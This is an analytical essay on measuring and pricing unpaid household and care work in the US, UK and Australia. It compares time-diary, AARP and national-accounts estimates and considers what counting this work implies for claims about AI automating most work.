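Counting time spent minding a child in full, even when the parent is also doing other work, recognises the responsibility involved. But a parent who folds laundry for an hour while minding a child then gets credit for two hours of work, whereas a nanny who did both would normally get one hour's wages.

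When Ahmed and Hegewisch estimated the money value of care, they gave secondary care half weight, so an hour of watching a toddler while doing the laundry counts as half an hour of care. They did this because the carer's attention is divided, and they describe the result as deliberately conservative. But in their tables of hours, they count secondary care in full. The half weight is a convention, not a measurement of how much attention people give. A quiet afternoon with a ten-year-old in the next room probably takes less than half of the carer's attention, and bath time with a baby nearby might take more.

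The weight given to secondary care changes the size of the denominator. Secondary care averaged about 1.4 hours a day across men and women in 2024. With none of it added to the 2025 figures, unpaid work is 3.4 hours a day, or 51 per cent of all work. Adding it at half weight raises unpaid work to 4.1 hours, or 55 per cent, and adding it at full weight raises it to 4.8 hours, or 59 per cent.

A fourth option would be to count each clock hour only once, and treat it as work if any part of it was work. Minding a child while doing the laundry would add nothing, because the laundry already counts, but minding a child during a film would add the length of the film. For adults living with a child under 13, this method would add at most 3.3 of the 5.1 hours. It fits the third-person criterion rather well, since it roughly matches what a family would pay for if it hired someone.

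Even the secondary figures omit some care. Secondary childcare time ends when the last child under 13 goes to bed, though a family would still have to pay a babysitter after that. Ahmed and Hegewisch point out that the survey doesn't record background supervision of teenagers or of younger adults with disabilities. It also doesn't interview anyone under 15, so it misses the time a 13-year-old spends looking after her brothers.

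Planning is also easy to miss. Someone who plans the week's meals in the shower will report only the shower. Apart from care, the American Time Use Survey (ATUS) doesn't ask what else people were doing at the same time, so it can't be used to estimate how many hours they spend planning during other activities.

### AARP's 49.5 billion hours

Published figures differ most on care for adults. AARP's *Economic Value of Family Caregiving Reaches $1 Trillion Dollars Annually* (2026) puts the total at 49.5 billion hours a year, provided by 59 million people. AARP is an American organisation for people aged 50 and over that campaigns for family carers.

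The 2025 diaries imply about a quarter of that. People averaged 0.05 hours a day caring for or helping adults in their own household and 0.07 hours for adults outside it. Over 365 days and 273 million people, that comes to about 12 billion hours. Because the daily averages are rounded to the nearest hundredth of an hour, the true total could be about a billion hours higher or lower.

Much of the gap comes from the coding rules. If a man cooks for his frail wife, cleans the house and sits with her in the evening, the diary records cooking, housework and leisure rather than care. The ATUS picks up this time with separate questions. Interviewers ask people who look after someone aged 65 or over with an ageing-related condition which of the day's activities they did as care.

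The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unpaid Eldercare in the United States* (2025) reports that there were 38.2 million unpaid carers for older people in 2023 and 2024. They averaged 1.07 hours of care a day each, or about 15 billion hours a year together. Only 18 per cent of that time is recorded in the time diaries as caring for or helping someone. Household activities make up 23 per cent, and leisure makes up 34 per cent, half of it watching television.

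The 12 billion and 15 billion hours overlap only slightly. About 12 billion of the 15 billion eldercare hours are recorded elsewhere in the diaries, so a broad count of adult care comes to about 24 billion hours. This explains about a third of the gap between the diaries and AARP, whose total is still twice the broad count.

Part of the remaining difference arises because the sources count care for different people. AARP counts help for adults of any age, including younger people with disabilities. The eldercare questions cover only care for people aged 65 and over, and the direct care categories miss most of the background time spent with younger adults.

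The AARP and Bureau estimates differ more in hours per carer than in the number of carers. AARP found that 51 million people look after someone aged 50 or over, for an average of 26 hours a week. The Bureau's eldercare providers average about seven and a half hours. Even the daily carers among them average only 23 hours, though those looking after a spouse or partner average 32.

The Bureau counts anyone who gave care more than once in the previous three or four months, including many who help only occasionally, and then measures what they did on one particular day. AARP bases its estimate on carers' own reports of their weekly hours. Nearly a quarter of them reported 40 hours or more, according to AARP's *New Report Reveals Crisis Point for America's 63 Million Family Caregivers* (2025). People who report a weekly total may include time when they were on call but doing something else, or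 may base it on a demanding week.

Carers could report more hours than the American Time Use Survey would count. Lori Carter, 57, who was interviewed for AARP's *Family Caregivers Account for $1 Trillion in Essential Care*, lives with her 93-year-old mother and is "effectively on duty around the clock". She could reasonably report a very large number of hours, but the survey's eldercare questions never count time when the carer was asleep or washing, even if she was likely to be called in the night.

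AARP's survey with the National Alliance for Caregiving also covers a wide range of tasks. It found that 84 per cent of family carers help with at least three "instrumental activities of daily living", such as shopping, cooking and managing money (National Alliance for Caregiving, 2025). In a time diary, much of this help would count as housework or shopping if the carer lived with the person receiving it.

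AARP's average of 27 hours a week seems to apply to people who are currently providing care, not to all 59 million who did so during the year. If all 59 million carers worked 27 hours every week, they would provide 83 billion hours a year. But AARP states that only about 37 million provide care in any given month. At 27 hours a week, 37 million people would provide 52 billion hours a year, which is close to the published total.

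The diary total is closer to the time people spend on identifiable tasks, while AARP's total is closer to the time somebody has to be available. A family that wanted to replace Carter might need to cover all of that time. Either total could be used in a measure of AI automation, but adding AARP's 49.5 billion hours to the diary total for unpaid work would double-count the cooking and cleaning that carers do for their relatives.

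## How is an hour of unpaid work given a money value?

Unpaid work has no price, so economists usually value it using a wage. The replacement cost method uses the wage of someone hired to do the work, while the opportunity cost method uses the wage that the person doing it could have earned in that time. The choice of method can determine whether the value rises or falls over time. Gautham and Folbre (2026), in *Household Production Time and Inequality in Material Living Standards in the U.S.*, found that the average value of American households' unpaid work fell by 25 per cent between 1965 and 2018 when valued at a housekeeper's wage, but rose by about 46 per cent when valued at people's own wages.

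### A lawyer and a cashier

The two methods multiply hours by different wages:

replacement cost = hours spent on each activity × wage of someone hired to do it, added up over all activities

opportunity cost = each person's unpaid hours × that person's own wage after tax, added up over all people

Suppose a lawyer who earns $100 an hour and a cashier who earns $15 an hour each do 10 hours of housework a week, and a housekeeper costs $18 an hour. The replacement cost is $180 a week for each of them. The opportunity cost before tax is $1,000 for the lawyer and $150 for the cashier.

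Tax narrows the gap a little, because people give up only the pay they would have kept after tax. If the lawyer keeps $65 of each extra $100 and the cashier keeps $13.50 of each extra $15, their opportunity costs are $650 and $135.

The $18 hourly value is realistic for the United States. In *Unpaid Household Work* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, valued about 3.7 hours of unpaid work a day at around $70, or roughly $19 an hour.

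The $180 is what either household would have to pay a housekeeper for the same hours. The $650 and $135 are what the lawyer and the cashier give up by doing the housework themselves, assuming they could have spent the time at work. These last two figures help people decide whether to hire someone, as Payne points out in *Recommendations for the effective measurement of unpaid household services*, a guidance note for the revision of the SNA. The lawyer could pay a housekeeper $18, work for the extra hour and end up $47 better off, while the cashier would end up $4.50 worse off.

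Some statisticians simplify opportunity cost by valuing everyone's time at the average wage for the whole economy. If the lawyer and the cashier were the whole economy, the average would be $57.50 an hour, and each person's 10 hours of weekly housework would be valued at $575. This treats them equally but no longer measures the wage either gives up.

### Which replacement worker?

The simplest form of replacement cost uses one wage for every task, as if the family had hired a general housekeeper. The BEA uses the average hourly pay of people employed in private homes. Gautham and Folbre use the wages of maids and housekeeping cleaners.

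The alternative is to value each task at a specialist's wage. Zacharias, Rios-Avila and colleagues (2024) prefer this approach in *Integrating Nonmarket Consumption into the Bureau of Labor Statistics Consumer Expenditure Survey* and chose the wages below. The ranges show how average rates differed between nine regions of the United States, in 2019 dollars.

| Activity | Whose wage | Hourly rate |
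|---|---|---|
| Cooking | Cooks | $11–16 |
| Other housework and shopping | Workers in private homes | $12–14 |
| Care of adults | Nursing assistants | $13–17 |
| Active childcare | Preschool and kindergarten teachers | $15–19 |
| Supervising children | Half the active childcare rate | $7.50–9.50 |

Specialist wages fit the tasks better, but they can overvalue amateur work. If a householder takes four hours to fix a tap that a plumber would fix in twenty minutes, four hours at a plumber's wage overstates the value of the repair. The Inter-Secretariat Working Group on National Accounts, in its *Guidance note on unpaid household activities*, recommends specialist wages but warns against using those of highly qualified people for tasks such as cooking and building. For home improvements, Payne suggests using a wage from lower down the range, such as the 25th-percentile wage for labourers. The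 BEA used specialist wages in the past but now uses the general wage. Gautham and Folbre follow the BEA because adjusting specialist wages for amateur work is difficult.

A third variant prices every hour at the minimum wage. The ILO did this for its global total of 16.4 billion hours a day, which came to $11 trillion a year according to a letter by the US senator Bob Casey. That is only about $1.84 an hour, because the method uses the low minimum wages of poorer countries. Where the law sets a minimum wage, it is easy to find and gives a cautious figure, but it depends on what legislators decided rather than what a replacement would charge.

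### Problems with opportunity cost

If a lawyer and a cashier each spend an hour making the same lasagne, the opportunity cost method, which uses forgone pay, values the lawyer's hour at $65 and the cashier's at $13.50. The economist Peter Hill objected that this makes the value depend on who does the work instead of what work they do (quoted in Schreyer and Diewert, *Household Production, Leisure, and Living Standards*, 2014). National accounts don't value paid meals this way, since a restaurant can't charge more for a lasagne made by a former lawyer.

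People without jobs have no obvious wage to use, which is a large gap because retired people do a lot of unpaid work. Researchers can use the average wage of workers of similar age, education and sex, as Gautham and Folbre did when they tested the method. But a retired teacher who spends the morning with her grandson hasn't given up a morning's salary if no school would employ her.

Even people with jobs can't always earn an hour's pay by doing an hour less housework. A salaried lawyer who works late may earn nothing extra, and a cashier who wants more shifts may not get them. Schreyer and Diewert cite involuntary part-time work, legal limits on working hours and compulsory retirement as examples of such constraints.

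At best, a wage measures what the last hour of housework is worth to someone choosing between that hour and an hour of paid work. Earlier hours may be worth far more. Feeding a baby matters more than an extra hour of tidying, but the opportunity-cost method values both hours at the same wage.

### Problems with replacement cost

The replacement cost method assumes that an hour of a family member's work produces as much as an hour of a hired worker's. If a lawyer spends 10 hours on work that a housekeeper paid $18 an hour could do in six, the method values the work at $180, but hiring the housekeeper would cost $108. Economists can correct for this by multiplying the wage by a quality factor, here 0.6. The National Academies' panel proposed such a factor for specialist wages in *Beyond the Market*. Nobody has a good way to measure the factor, so most estimates set it at one.

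The error can go in either direction. A nursery worker looks after several children at once, so she provides more childcare in an hour than a parent looking after one child. But the child at home gets undivided attention from someone who knows him well. Payne notes that grandparents' care can be much better than paid care, and that home cooking is sometimes better than restaurant food.

Replacement-cost estimates should also avoid double counting when someone does two tasks at once. Payne's rule is to count the hour once if a family would need to hire only one worker for both tasks, and twice if it would need two. A live-in nanny might cook and look after a child at the same time, but probably wouldn't also nurse a grandparent. Under this rule, a person's work can add up to more than 24 hours in a day.

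Zacharias and colleagues instead add half the value of active childcare when someone minds a child during housework. Suppose cooking is worth $13 an hour and active childcare $17. An hour of cooking while minding a toddler is then worth $13 plus half of $17, or $21.50, which is more than the $17 for an hour spent bathing or reading to the child. They defend the supplement by arguing that parents often do housework because they have to stay at home with a child anyway, but admit that its rate rests "more on intuition than evidence". Payne's rule seems more consistent with replacement cost, because it is based on what the family would have to buy.

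The most serious objection is that replacement cost builds the low pay of care jobs into the value of unpaid care. If employers underpay care workers, perhaps because most are women or because families can't afford more, the method undervalues the same work when relatives do it. Zacharias and colleagues respond by choosing better-paid occupations. For adult care, they use the average wage of nursing assistants ($15.99 an hour in 2021) instead of that of home health aides ($14.07). They argue that relatives bring one-to-one attention and knowledge of the person they look after.

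That argument has some force, but the adjustment changes what the figure measures. A family that hired an aide would still pay the aide's wage, so the unadjusted figure is closer to the family's actual bill. The higher, adjusted figure is partly a judgement about what good care ought to cost.

A housekeeper's wage may also be too low because much of the work comes at odd moments, not in blocks of time that a family could conveniently hire someone for. Someone hired to take a child to the toilet whenever he needs to go would expect pay for the waiting too. To allow for this, Gautham and Folbre repeated their calculations with double the housekeeper's wage. They chose the doubling arbitrarily, which shows how uncertain the level of any such estimate is.

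### When each method is right

Schreyer and Diewert show that the two methods measure different things. They start from a standard economic model in which people care about having a clean house but not about who cleans it. In that model, anyone who earns more after tax than a housekeeper charges would hire one and do no housework, but in practice many well-paid people cook and look after their children.

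To explain this, Schreyer and Diewert allow people to like or dislike the work itself. An hour that the lawyer spends with her daughter is then two things at once: labour that she could have hired, and an experience that she values. She goes on spending time at home until one more hour there is worth the same to her as the $65 she could earn. A hired worker could supply the labour for $18, so the remaining $47 must be what doing it herself is worth to her. In general:

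own wage after tax = replacement wage + value of doing the work oneself

For the cashier, the equation is $13.50 = $18 − $4.50. He prefers his job to cleaning, but not enough to justify paying a housekeeper.

Household labour is therefore worth the replacement wage, whoever does it. A person's own wage is the right price for measuring everything they get from their time, including leisure and the pleasure of being with their children, but only if they can choose their hours. An unemployed man can't swap an hour at home for an hour of paid work, so the model values both his housework and his leisure at the replacement wage.

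The model assumes that family members and hired workers are interchangeable, although it can include a quality factor. The $47 isn't a measure of parental love, because it also reflects whatever else the model leaves out, such as the trouble of finding a housekeeper or the lawyer's reluctance to give a stranger her keys.

Some researchers have tried to put a price on the experience of working more directly. Payne describes a method based on how often people feel bad while working. In American data, people felt bad during 25.6 per cent of paid work and 11.6 per cent of unpaid work, so paid work was 2.2 times as unpleasant by this measure. The method assumes that people need higher pay for less pleasant work, and so values an unpaid hour at 1 ÷ 2.2, or about 45 per cent, of a paid one. It gives little information about what the unpaid work would cost to replace.

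Gautham and Folbre chose replacement cost because they wanted to measure material living standards, meaning the services a household has rather than how much its members enjoy providing them. They also doubt that skill at housework varies with education as much as earnings do. The lawyer, for example, earns nearly seven times as much as the cashier but is unlikely to clean seven times as well. They accept that replacement cost has the opposite flaw, because it treats everyone as equally good at housework, and they call their approximation "pretty crude" in *The Shrinking Cushion of Unpaid Care* (2026).

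Their checks show that the conclusion about inequality varies much less with the method than any figure for what the work is worth. The average value of unpaid work per household, adjusted for inflation and household size, fell from $16,070 a year in 1965 to $12,030 in 2018 at a housekeeper's wage, and by 20 per cent at state minimum wages. Families were doing fewer hours, and these low wages didn't rise enough to compensate. People's own wages grew faster, especially at the top, so the value rose when measured by opportunity cost. But under every method, the gap between rich and poor households grew more when unpaid work was included than in market income alone.

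### Adding the cooker and the ingredients

Wages cover only the labour. A home-cooked dinner also uses a cooker and food, and full accounts of household production include both.

The input method adds up everything that goes into the work. Bridgman (2026), in *Introducing Expanded Indicators in the U.S. Household Production Economic Statistics*, sets out the BEA's version, which treats the household as a firm that makes no profit and sells its services to itself at market prices:

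value of household output = RK + WL + PM

K is the stock of equipment, such as washing machines and cars, and R is the cost of using it for a year. L is hours of unpaid work and W is the hourly wage. M is the quantity of materials and P is their price.

R covers wear and the return the family could have earned by investing the money elsewhere. An $800 washing machine that lasts ten years loses $80 of value a year. At 4 per cent interest, one of the options Payne offers, the family also forgoes $32 in the first year, so the machine's services are worth $112 that year.

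Suppose a home-cooked dinner takes an hour of work, valued at $18 using the housekeeper's wage, plus $1 for the use of kitchen equipment and $11 for ingredients. The dinner is worth $30, but only the $19 for work and equipment counts as value added, which statisticians would add to GDP to get extended GDP. GDP already includes the ingredients because a shop sold them. Bridgman uses the full $30 to compare home cooking with restaurants, because a restaurant bill also includes the food.

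Dividing equipment between tasks takes some guesswork. Bridgman splits appliances equally between cooking and housework, and leaves out homes and personal computers because people also use them for leisure. Care and shopping have only labour costs in these accounts. Errors in dividing the equipment probably matter little, since labour makes up most of the total.

The output method counts what the household produces, such as meals, miles driven or hours of care received, and multiplies each quantity by the market price of something similar. Subtracting the cost of materials gives the value added. If a restaurant charges $50 for the same dinner and the materials cost $11, the value added is $39, about twice the figure from the input method.

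In principle the two methods should agree, so comparing them is a useful check. After $1 is subtracted for equipment, the restaurant price implies that the hour of cooking was worth $38, not $18. The home cook may be more productive than a housekeeper's wage suggests. A more likely explanation is that the restaurant price also covers waiters, rent and profit, so the meal is a poor match for dinner at home.

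The methods can also diverge when one person looks after several children at once. If a mother minds three children for an hour, she does one hour of labour, but the children receive three hours of care in total. If her labour is valued at $18 an hour and a nursery charges, say, $10 an hour per child, the input method gives $18 and the output method gives $30.

The United Kingdom uses the output method for some services. In the Office for National Statistics' *Household Satellite Account, UK* (2026), the value of home-prepared food depends on the calories eaten at home. This value fell from a peak of 8.1 per cent of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic to 4.4 per cent in 2024, largely because households consumed fewer calories. The calculation doesn't require time diaries, but calorie data don't show who cooked. Payne estimates that covering just five kinds of service could take ten or more data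 sources.

The input method can value every kind of unpaid work using little more than a time-use survey and a wage survey. *Households' invisible input to the economy* (Marszalek, 2025) reports that statisticians agreed to use it for household accounts after long discussions.

### The right price for a claim about AI

Replacement cost suits claims about what AI could replace, because these claims are about tasks, not the people who do them. Suppose the lawyer and the cashier are a couple. She does 10 hours of cleaning a week, he does 10 hours of childcare, and a robot can do all of the cleaning but none of the childcare. If their work is valued at their own after-tax wages, the robot covers $650 of $785, or 83 per cent of the couple's unpaid work. If they swap chores, the robot covers only 17 per cent, although it can do the same tasks as before.

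Suppose a household spends equal hours on cleaning and childcare, and a machine does all the cleaning but none of the childcare. If every hour is valued at a housekeeper's wage, coverage is 50 per cent. At specialist wages of $13 for cleaning and $17 for childcare, it falls to 43 per cent. Specialist wages are probably the better choice, since machines may be able to do some tasks long before others and a single wage hides the difference in value between them. However, they make the result depend on the wage assigned to care. The lower that wage, the larger the share of the work a machine that only cleans will appear to do.

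The output method is better for checking whether a machine has done a job, because it values a clean floor the same however long a robot took to clean it. If a machine halves the time a family spends cleaning, the input method halves the labour value of that cleaning, even though the house is just as clean. The Working Group assumes that productivity in unpaid work does not change, because there is no agreed way to measure it. A claim about AI could avoid this misleading fall in value by using a fixed list of tasks and their wages from a date before machines took over much of the work.

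Opportunity cost still helps predict who would pay for such a machine. If it replaced an hour of housework for $16, it would cost less than the housekeeper, and the lawyer could gain by using it to work longer. The cashier, who takes home $13.50 an hour, would lose $2.50 on each extra hour worked.

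## Why do official estimates of its value differ so much?

The latest official figures put unpaid household work at 16 per cent of the economy in the United States and 52 per cent in the United Kingdom, although people in the two countries spend similar amounts of time on it. Most of the gap comes from differences in what each country's statisticians count and how they price it.

Some of it is just arithmetic. The American figure is a share of extended GDP, which is GDP plus the value of household production, while the British figure is a share of GDP alone. Converting one into the other is simple:

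share of extended GDP = share of GDP ÷ (1 + share of GDP)

The British figure of 52 per cent is a share of GDP, while the American figure of 16 per cent is a share of extended GDP, which includes unpaid household work. As a share of GDP, the American figure is 19 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for Britain. The shares of extended GDP are 16 per cent for America and 34 per cent (0.52 ÷ 1.52) for Britain.

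### Two American estimates

The American 16 per cent comes from Bridgman's June 2026 working paper for the BEA. Its tables for 2024 show household value added of about $5.65 trillion. The GAO published an estimate three months later. It used time diaries from 2021 to 2024 and valued unpaid household work in 2024 at $5.6 trillion to $6.0 trillion, or 19.2 to 20.2 per cent of GDP.

The GAO reports an average of 3.72 hours of household work a day, worth around $70, but these averages seem to cover only the 87.3 per cent of people who did any household work on a given day. Multiplying $70 by 365 days and all of the roughly 270 million people aged 15 and over gives $6.9 trillion, which is more than the GAO's own total. Counting only 87.3 per cent of them gives $6.0 trillion. The average for everyone would then be about 3.25 hours a day.

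The two American totals are close, though probably partly by luck, because the estimates differ in how much they attribute to care and to other work. The GAO values care at $1.1 trillion to $1.4 trillion and domestic tasks at $4.3 trillion to $4.4 trillion, while the BEA values care at $0.8 trillion and everything else at $4.8 trillion. The BEA includes the cost of using cars and appliances, which raises the domestic side, and it counts travel as a separate category. It also values all work at the same household worker's wage, whereas the GAO may have used a higher wage for care.

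Bridgman also reports that household production makes up 30 per cent of extended consumer spending, nearly twice its share of extended GDP. One reason is that everything households produce is for consumption, while GDP also includes investment and government services. The other is that the spending figure includes materials, such as the ingredients of a home-cooked dinner. Materials add about $1.9 trillion, including $1.5 trillion for cooking, which brings the household total to $7.5 trillion.

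### Adding secondary childcare

The GAO's main estimate leaves out secondary childcare. Its upper estimate is $7.4 trillion, about a quarter of GDP, according to *Washington Finally Measured Your Unpaid Labor* (2026), a Bureaucracy Times blog post about the GAO report. That is $1.4 trillion more than the main estimate, presumably because it includes secondary childcare. If so, including it doubles the estimated value of care.

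The GAO's $7.4 trillion and the BEA's $7.5 trillion cover different things, so their closeness doesn't confirm either estimate. The BEA's figure includes groceries, fuel and cleaning supplies but no secondary childcare.

The table puts the American and British estimates on the same two bases.

| Estimate for 2024 | Value | Share of GDP | Share of extended GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEA | $5.65 trillion | 19% | 16% |
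| GAO, main estimate | $5.6–6.0 trillion | 19–20% | 16–17% |
| GAO, upper figure | $7.4 trillion | 25% | 20% |
| United Kingdom | £1.5 trillion | 52% | 34% |
| United Kingdom without transport | £1.0 trillion | 36% | 27% |

Even with secondary childcare, the American figure is only about half the British one.

### Pricing car journeys as taxi rides

Transport explains more of the remaining gap than any other item that can be compared directly. The Office for National Statistics valued unpaid transport at £458 billion in 2024, more than any other household service in its account. That is nearly a third of the British total and about 16 per cent of GDP. In the BEA's tables, transport comes to $932 billion, or 3 per cent of GDP.

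| Share of GDP, 2024 | United States (BEA) | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | 3% | 16% |
| Preparing food | 5% | 4% |
| Everything else | 11% | 32% |
| Total | 19% | 52% |

Transport accounts for about 13 points of the 33-percentage-point gap between the two countries' estimates. Their statisticians disagree about which journeys to count and what price to put on them.

The BEA leaves out commuting and leisure trips because, according to Bridgman, nobody can delegate them to a person outside the household. The British account includes all trips in which people drive themselves, as well as walking and cycling when they replace paid transport. Both approaches are presented as following the third-person criterion. A commuter can't send someone else to the office in her place, but she can pay someone to drive her there, so the British reading seems closer to the criterion's wording,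 at least for driving.

On a rough calculation, counting more journeys would narrow the gap between the American and British estimates for transport but not close it. American time diaries contain at most about 40 more minutes of travel a day that the British definition might include. At $18 an hour, that time would be worth about $1.2 trillion a year, or 4 per cent of GDP. Adding it and the rest of the cost of running the cars would raise American transport from 3 per cent of GDP to perhaps 8, which is still only half the British share.

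Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the price used to value the work. In the previous edition of its estimates, from December 2025, the Office for National Statistics lists miles travelled and taxi prices among its main sources for transport, and subtracts some of what households spend on fuel, tyres and the like. At a housekeeper's wage of $18 an hour, a 20-minute drive across town is worth $6, plus something for wear on the car. A taxi might charge $25 for the same journey. The fare also has to cover the driver's time waiting for customers, the trip back with an empty cab and the firm's profit.

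The main argument for using taxi fares is that they are a real market price. But few people would take a taxi to work every day if they couldn't drive. They would take the bus, move closer or travel less. Valuing every journey at close to a taxi fare therefore probably overstates what households would pay to replace their own driving.

The British definition still counts riding in a self-driving car as unpaid transport, because someone has to supervise the car. On that reasoning, a journey in a car that needed no supervision would not count.

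### Where the other 20 points come from

The British account mostly values what households produce, while the BEA adds up the value of what they put in, such as hours of work. The British method doesn't always give a higher figure. The two countries' figures for preparing food are nearly the same, although the British figure is based on calories eaten at home and the BEA's on hours spent preparing meals.

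Childcare probably makes a bigger difference. The American figure counts an hour only when childcare was a parent's main activity. The British figure includes all the time children spend outside nurseries, schools and other formal settings, on the assumption that someone unpaid is responsible for them. In 2019, children under five spent an average of 720 of the year's 8,760 hours in formal care, which leaves 22 hours a day of unpaid care, nights included. Statisticians value this time at what a childminder charges per child, so two children looked after together count twice. This approach includes much of the supervision that the main American estimates leave out. The BEA values all childcare at $667 billion, just over 2 per cent of GDP.

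Adult care prices differ too. The British account bases them on the cost of residential care homes, which includes buildings and managers, whereas the BEA uses a household worker's wage.

Even where Britain adds up inputs, as it does for cleaning, repairs and gardening, its method differs slightly from the American one. In an older methods annex, the Office for National Statistics adds an estimated profit to the cost of labour, whereas the BEA assumes that households make no profit. The British office adds it because a cleaning firm's price includes profit. Without the adjustment, the recorded value of the same cleaning would drop whenever a family stopped paying a firm and did the work itself.

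The British account also includes volunteering through organisations, which isn't one of the seven services in the BEA's tables. Volunteering adds to the gap, though probably not by much.

The total can move by several percentage points of GDP depending on which goods statisticians subtract as inputs to household services, even if people do the same work at home. In last year's edition, British household services were worth £1.7 trillion in 2023, or 61 per cent of GDP. In this year's edition, they were worth £1.5 trillion in 2024, or 52 per cent. The share had stayed close to 61 per cent for most of the previous decade, so a real fall of nine points in one year is hard to believe. The statisticians had changed their rules on which goods to subtract, and the new rules lowered the estimates back to 2005.

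The BEA has made a change in the same direction. It used to include all of a household's durable goods, even pleasure boats. Bridgman includes only those he can link to a household service, and only half the use of cars. This lowered the estimate of household production by a few percentage points but did not change its pattern over time.

### How much the wage matters

Australia's estimates show the effect of the wage most clearly because they value the same hours at two different wages. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *5 new insights into unpaid care* (2026) reports that Australians did 12.3 billion hours of unpaid care in the September quarter of 2025. This care was worth A$461.1 billion at the wage for the equivalent paid occupation (about A$37 an hour) and A$306 billion at the minimum wage (about A$25 an hour). The choice of wage alone therefore raises the estimate by half.

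These figures cover three months, so they can't be compared directly with a year's GDP. They also cover a different range of work from the American and British accounts. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Update to measuring unpaid care in the Labour Account* (2026) counts household tasks such as gardening, repairs and car maintenance only where someone depends on care. If a child of 14 or under lives in the household, half the time spent on these tasks counts as childcare. The Bureau leaves out the other half because adults also do these tasks for themselves. It chose 50 per cent as a midpoint because the survey can't show the true split.

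Some cooking and housework can reasonably be counted as care, because children increase the amount a family has to do as well as needing direct care (Gautham 2024, *Parental Expenditures of Time and Money on Children in the U.S.*). In Australia, the exact share counted matters little for now, since these added tasks make up less than 5 per cent of care hours.

Even so, the Australian total is large, at nearly five hours a day for each of the country's roughly 28 million residents of all ages. An estimate that high probably includes a lot of supervision.

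American estimates of care alone vary just as widely. Ahmed and Hegewisch valued unpaid care at $1 trillion, or 3.6 per cent of GDP, using one set of wages and at more than $2.4 trillion using a higher set. Both figures count secondary care at half weight, so the difference comes from the wages used.

Estimates for adult care differ mostly because they count different numbers of hours. AARP values family care for adults at $1.01 trillion a year, more than six times the BEA's $155 billion. If the BEA's wage is around $18 an hour, its figure covers roughly 9 billion hours of care, compared with AARP's 49.5 billion. AARP's slightly higher wage, about $20 an hour, adds a little to the gap. AARP's total for adults alone is almost as large as the low end of the GAO's figure for adults and children together.

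None of the American, British or Australian figures above uses opportunity cost, which values an hour of housework at what the person doing it could have earned. In a rich country, this method would usually give a higher total, because most people earn more than a housekeeper. If Americans' pay after tax averaged $28 an hour, for example, the roughly 320 billion hours behind the GAO's estimate would be worth $9.0 trillion, or 31 per cent of GDP, instead of 19 or 20 per cent. The change in method alone would close about a third of the gap with Britain.

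Cross-country comparisons work better when one team values the unpaid work in every country. *Including unpaid household activities*, an older working paper from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, used time-use surveys to estimate how counting this work would affect GDP in all seven G7 economies. Readers who want to know whether the British do more unpaid work than Americans would learn more from such a study than from comparing a British estimate based on taxi fares with an American one based on housekeepers' wages.

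The ILO's global estimate is the lowest relative to GDP. Its $11 trillion for unpaid care work, which Casey cited when he asked the GAO for its study, equalled 9 per cent of world GDP. The same estimate implies that unpaid work takes up about 41 per cent of all working hours. Its share of GDP is much smaller because the ILO valued the work at minimum wages.

### Growth rates differ less

The estimates differ much less on how fast the economy has grown. Between 2014 and 2023, British GDP grew by 47 per cent before adjusting for inflation, or by 46 per cent with household services included, as valued in last year's edition. In the United States, GDP grew by an average of 6.3 per cent a year from 1965 to 2020, also before adjusting for inflation, and by 6.1 per cent with household production included, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *$6 trillion a year in unpaid labor isn’t counted in GDP*.

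The American difference arose partly because many women moved from unpaid work at home into paid jobs. GDP included what they produced in those jobs but not the household work they stopped doing. Over 55 years, a difference of 0.2 percentage points a year adds up to about a tenth of the size of the economy.

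## How does counting unpaid work change what AI must do?

If unpaid work counts, AI must handle far more physical tasks to do "most work". AI software could take over about half of American paid work, at least in part, but only about 5 per cent of unpaid hours are clearly work for a computer. An AI system that did most paid work could therefore fall well short of doing most paid and unpaid work combined, depending on how much weight unpaid work gets.

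### Digital, embodied and relational hours

A rule divides unpaid activities into three groups. An activity is relational if its result depends on interaction with another person, which here means nearly all direct care. Otherwise, it is digital if someone in another city could do all of it with a computer and a phone, and embodied if they couldn't.

Researchers who study paid jobs draw similar lines. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) gives the lowest score to tasks that need physical manipulation, bodily presence or complex social and emotional processing, and the highest to tasks that people can do largely through digital interfaces. This puts scrubbing a bath in the same group as comforting a child, though a machine would need quite different abilities for the two. *Where can AI be used?* (Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues, 2026) separates them by dividing work activities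 into acting on information, acting on physical objects and interacting with others, with some activities in more than one group.

The table applies the digital, embodied and relational rule to the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 2025. The rows add up to slightly less than the official total of 3.44 hours because of rounding.

| Group | Activities | Hours a day | Share of unpaid hours |
|---|---|---|---|
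| Digital | Household management, such as finances and planning | 0.17 | 5% |
| Embodied | Cooking, cleaning, laundry, gardening, repairs, pets | 1.77 | 51% |
| Embodied | Shopping for goods | 0.30 | 9% |
| Embodied | Travel for shopping, household tasks and care | 0.42 | 12% |
| Relational | Care and help for children and adults | 0.52 | 15% |
| Mixed | Volunteering | 0.12 | 3% |
| Unsorted | Using services, such as seeing a doctor or getting a haircut | 0.12 | 3% |

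Embodied work takes up about 72 per cent of unpaid hours. Care takes up 15 per cent, or 19 per cent including related travel. Much of this care is physical too. Averaged over everyone aged 15 and over, physical care of children in the household, such as washing and dressing them, takes 9 minutes a day, while reading to them, talking with them and helping with homework take about 3 minutes.

Unpaid household and care work is mostly physical, but the AI industry has concentrated on information work. Cai and colleagues classified 13,275 AI applications and 20.8 million robots by the activity they help with, and estimated that information activities account for 72 per cent of their market value and physical activities for 12 per cent.

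### Doubtful cases

Shopping is the largest activity that is hard to classify as digital or embodied. People can choose and pay for groceries entirely online, but most still go to the shop. On an average day in 2025, 40 per cent of people bought something or used a service, and 37 per cent travelled to do so. The table therefore lists shopping as embodied.

If all shopping for goods counted as digital, the digital share would rise from 5 to 14 per cent. It would reach 21 per cent if every shopping trip also disappeared, although some of those trips are to doctors and hairdressers. However, when an AI system orders groceries, a paid worker takes them off the shelf and carries them to the door, so some of the physical work moves from unpaid to paid.

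Helping with homework is harder to classify but matters much less, because it averages about a minute a day. Software can explain fractions, but a parent's help may mostly be getting the child to sit down and try. Cai and colleagues place teaching a skill under both information and interaction, which seems right for homework help.

Driving a child somewhere is an embodied task, at least until the car can drive itself. A teenager could then travel alone, but a five-year-old would still need an adult. Travel to care for household members, which includes the school run, takes about five minutes a day. All the travel in the table totals 25 minutes a day, so driverless cars could affect far more unpaid time than homework software could.

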